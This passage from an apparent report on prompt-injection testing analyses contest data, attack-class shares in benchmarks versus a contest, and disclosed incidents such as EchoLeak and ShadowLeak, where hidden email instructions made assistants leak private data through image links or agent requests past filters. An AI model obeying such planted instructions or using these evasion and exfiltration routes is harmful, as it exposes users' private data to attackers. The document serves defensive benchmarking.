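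Phase 1 had 40 versions of this task, one for each combination of four levels, two models and five defences. The levels varied how many emails the assistant read and whether it had to find the attacker's email by searching. At the fourth level, the attacker also had to steal a profit forecast from another email. The defences were Spotlighting, a Microsoft text classifier, an LLM judge, TaskTracker (which looks for changes in a model's internal activations as it reads the emails), and a combination of all four.

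Attackers didn't see the assistant's replies, its system prompt or the exact name of its email tool. But they knew how each defence worked, learned after every attempt which steps had succeeded, and could fail as often as they liked. A stranger who emails a real assistant would usually know much less.

Even so, fewer than 1% of the roughly 371,000 submissions in Phase 1 succeeded. The assistant read about 362,000 of them, with these results.

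| Step reached | Undetected emails | Detected emails |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant read the email | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Address was correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Message was also correct | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Most emails in both columns failed because the assistant never called the tool. It called the tool for 4% of undetected emails and 19% of detected ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this difference as a trade-off between evading detection and influencing the model. Some of it may come from Spotlighting, which makes the model less likely to obey emails but doesn't flag them. Detection still mattered, since detectors caught about 88% of the emails that completed every other step.

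So a class can be common in the contest without working well. Harder defences also add more submissions to the record. Teams that beat the text classifier made 89 failed submissions on average before their first success, while those that beat the LLM judge made 506. The 292 teams in Phase 1 averaged about 1,270 submissions each, so a few persistent teams could have a large effect on the class shares.

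### What the attackers wrote

Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,000 attack templates from Phase 1 with PIAtlas and compared them with the benchmark templates from their audit. The last column below leaves out ASB, whose 2,000 templates repeat five wrappers.

| Class | Contest | All benchmarks | Benchmarks without ASB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 76% | 35% | 32% |
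| Obfuscation | 69% | 5% | 9% |
| Social engineering | 67% | 29% | 52% |
| Scenario framing | 4% | 14% | 24% |
| Output coercion | 12% | 8% | 15% |

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that adaptive attackers favour classes that benchmarks under-sample. The evidence is strongest for obfuscation. Its share of the contest falls only to 63% when corrected with the first author's hand labels, and no benchmark in the audit has more than 30%. The evidence is much weaker for social engineering, whose corrected contest share is 59%, not far above the 52% for benchmarks without ASB. AgentDojo has larger shares of both structural spoofing and social engineering than the contest, so a developer who already uses it would mainly need to add obfuscation.

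The attackers also combined more classes in each template. About 77% of the contest templates use at least three, compared with fewer than a quarter of the benchmark templates. A suite that tests one class at a time would contain few attacks like these.

The contest's rules probably explain part of the mix. Attackers who face a text classifier have good reason to disguise their text. The top teams often used fake markers of a new conversation turn, which may not work on an application that strips them, as the organisers did in Phase 2. Scenario framing's share may be only 4% because of the attackers' goal. Role-play is often used to get around safety training, but a request to send a harmless confirmation message wouldn't normally trigger a refusal. The low share is therefore a poor reason to leave scenario framing out of a suite, especially as AutoPI succeeded with it on AgentDojo.

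The sample comes from roughly the first half of Phase 1's labelled submissions and includes every one of those marked as having triggered the email tool, so it over-represents emails that influenced the model. It also pools both models, although Abdelnabi and colleagues found that direct instructions worked on one while the other usually required emails that seemed relevant to the user's task. It pools all the defences too, so a builder can't use the table to choose tests for a particular defence.

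### Thirteen disclosed incidents

Damianakis and Psounis also classified thirteen attacks on real products that researchers disclosed between 2024 and 2026. All thirteen use instruction manipulation. In their basic form, four use it alone, six combine it with one other class, and three combine it with two. Structural spoofing appears in five attacks and obfuscation in only one, though researchers documented an obfuscated variant of another.

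Many of the attacks relied on unusual delivery. Attackers could put instructions in comments that a code-hosting site doesn't display, in tiny white type in a document, or in a web link that fills in the user's message. Damianakis and Psounis count these as delivery because the model receives ordinary text, so a suite's class row wouldn't show whether the suite tests them.

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, needed both careful wording and a way to get data out. According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), the attacker only had to send an email, and the victim didn't have to click anything. Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions, which got past Microsoft's injection filter because they addressed the human reader and never mentioned AI. Copilot's answer then included an image link containing private data. The link took a form that another filter missed, and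 an approved Microsoft service fetched the image and passed the data to the attacker.

PIAtlas puts the text in two classes, instruction manipulation and social engineering. The email suite covers both by email but could still miss this attack. Its judge checks the mail log for forwarded messages, and data leaked through an image link wouldn't appear there, so the suite would record the leak as a failed attack. The declaration should list the exit routes that the judge monitors, including links, images and tool calls.

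These incidents are better evidence of what researchers can demonstrate than of what criminals do. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). A researcher who gets a simple instruction to work has little reason to add more classes. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that their set is small and biased towards systems connected to tools. Even a random sample this small couldn't rule out more complex attacks. If 20% of all attacks used more than three classes, a random sample of thirteen would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.8^13 ≈ 0.05).

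Criminal attacks may also go unnoticed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, in which hidden instructions in an email made ChatGPT's research agent send data from a Gmail inbox to an attacker's address. The request came from the ChatGPT service itself, so the victim's browser and the company's monitoring might have no record of it.

Web scans come closer to recording real attackers. Damianakis and Psounis cite one scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, and Google's finding that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. They don't report the PIAtlas classes of these injections, so the figures show activity but not which classes to test.

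The evidence on obfuscation differs so much between the contest and the incidents that a builder shouldn't set test weights from either. Both are more useful for finding tests that a suite lacks. For the email suite, a builder could draw on the contest to add emails that combine a disguised instruction with a fake system message, and on the incidents to add tests for hidden text and leaks through images.

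### How quickly attacks change

Iyer and colleagues collected 6,366 mentions of attacks in the research literature. In 1,173 of them, or about 18%, the paper presented the attack as its own. This share, which they call the apparent novelty rate, fell from 26.9% in the second half of 2023 to 14.7% a year later, then rose to 20.4% in the first half of 2026. They call it "apparent" because their language model sometimes missed lesser-known attacks, and in one check it found 76 of 85.

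The 18% depends heavily on how many older attacks each paper discusses, and it isn't the share of attacks that need a new class. A paper that introduces one attack and compares it with four others has a rate of 20%, whether the new attack is a minor variant or an entirely new idea. The rate can also stay steady while the number of new attacks grows. Papers claimed 142 new attacks in the second half of 2024 and 357 in the first half of 2026, even though collection ended on 10 April 2026.

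Most new attacks seem to fit existing classes. Iyer and colleagues dropped 161 attacks that matched no leaf and concluded that none was a new type missing from the scheme. However, they built the scheme from the same literature, which weakens this evidence. New techniques can also fall into broad leaves without visibly changing the scheme. Sixty leaves each hold at least ten distinct techniques, and the largest, for altered images, holds 126 attacks.

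The mix of targets has changed more clearly. System and tool hijacking grew from 5% of distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 16% in the first half of 2026, while safety bypass fell from 92% to 74%. The email suite, with ninety jailbreaks and ten hijacking attempts, is closer to the 2023 mix than to the 2026 one. These percentages cover attacks that researchers published, so they don't show that criminals changed targets at the same rate. The 2023 figures also come from only 42 papers.

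Iyer and colleagues suggest that the gap in benchmark coverage may be widening because no benchmark covers hijacking or information exfiltration, but their own audit lists InjecAgent and AgentDojo as covering both. Those benchmarks test the two targets only through indirect injection, and this limitation matters more as attacks on those targets grow.

A suite's results can go out of date even when its attack classes are still current. The contest's original text classifier caught 60.4% of the Phase 1 emails that had triggered the email tool, but only 42.5% of such emails from Phase 2, which began less than six weeks after Phase 1 ended. The Phase 2 emails had to get past stronger defences, including a blocklist that rejected paraphrases of earlier attacks. A builder who tested the classifier only on the Phase 1 emails would have overestimated its protection against the later ones.

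The LLM judge's detection rate, however, fell only from 99.4% to 96.5%, and TaskTracker's rose. The age of a result therefore matters more for some defences than for others, and a builder has to run new attacks to find out which.

### When a scheme needs a new class

Damianakis and Psounis allow a new class in PIAtlas only if a proposed class meets all four of these conditions:

- It works through a mechanism that no existing class covers.
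- It can't become a technique of an existing class without changing that mechanism.
- It recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
- A defence targets it that is distinct from the defences for existing classes.

A proposed class that fails either of the first two conditions becomes a technique or sub-technique. For example, an attack that gradually leads a model to a harmful request counts as social engineering because it relies on earlier commitments, and its use of several messages is part of delivery. Planting instructions in an agent's memory is likewise a new way to deliver familiar constructions.

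These conditions keep the scheme stable, but they can delay recognition of a real threat, because an attack with a new mechanism has no class of its own until it has appeared in three sources. The fourth condition is harder to justify, because it would exclude a new mechanism if nobody knew of a distinct defence against it, even though testers would have good reason to include the attack. A declaration therefore needs an "unclassified" row for attacks that the current scheme doesn't describe.

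Classes can also merge. Damianakis and Psounis would merge two classes if models turned out to handle the relevant parts of the text in a single decision, or if one class could express all the other's techniques without changing how they work. They say that merging social engineering with scenario framing would still make sense, but would lose a useful distinction.

Such a merger would raise the ten-email suite's coverage from two of six classes (33%) to two of five (40%) without adding a test. Scenario framing would also drop off the list of gaps, because the two emails with a false claim of authority would count towards the merged class.

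A reader can detect this only if the declaration identifies the version of the scheme. The email suite's entry, "PIAtlas, 2026", isn't precise enough, because the PIAtlas paper lists 131 sub-techniques and AutoPI uses a version from the same year with 132. Someone who had tested all 131 could truthfully claim complete coverage under the paper's version but not AutoPI's.

The builder should keep every attack text, even if the suite is private, and relabel the texts when the scheme changes. Relabelling doesn't require new runs, because the attacks and the target's responses stay the same. Publishing the old and new rows together would show how much of a change in coverage came from the labels and how much from new tests.

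The declaration should also include when the builder last searched for new attacks, separate from the date of the test run. If the email suite's builder had relied on the collection that Iyer and colleagues completed on 10 April, a run on 5 October would have used a list of attacks nearly six months old.
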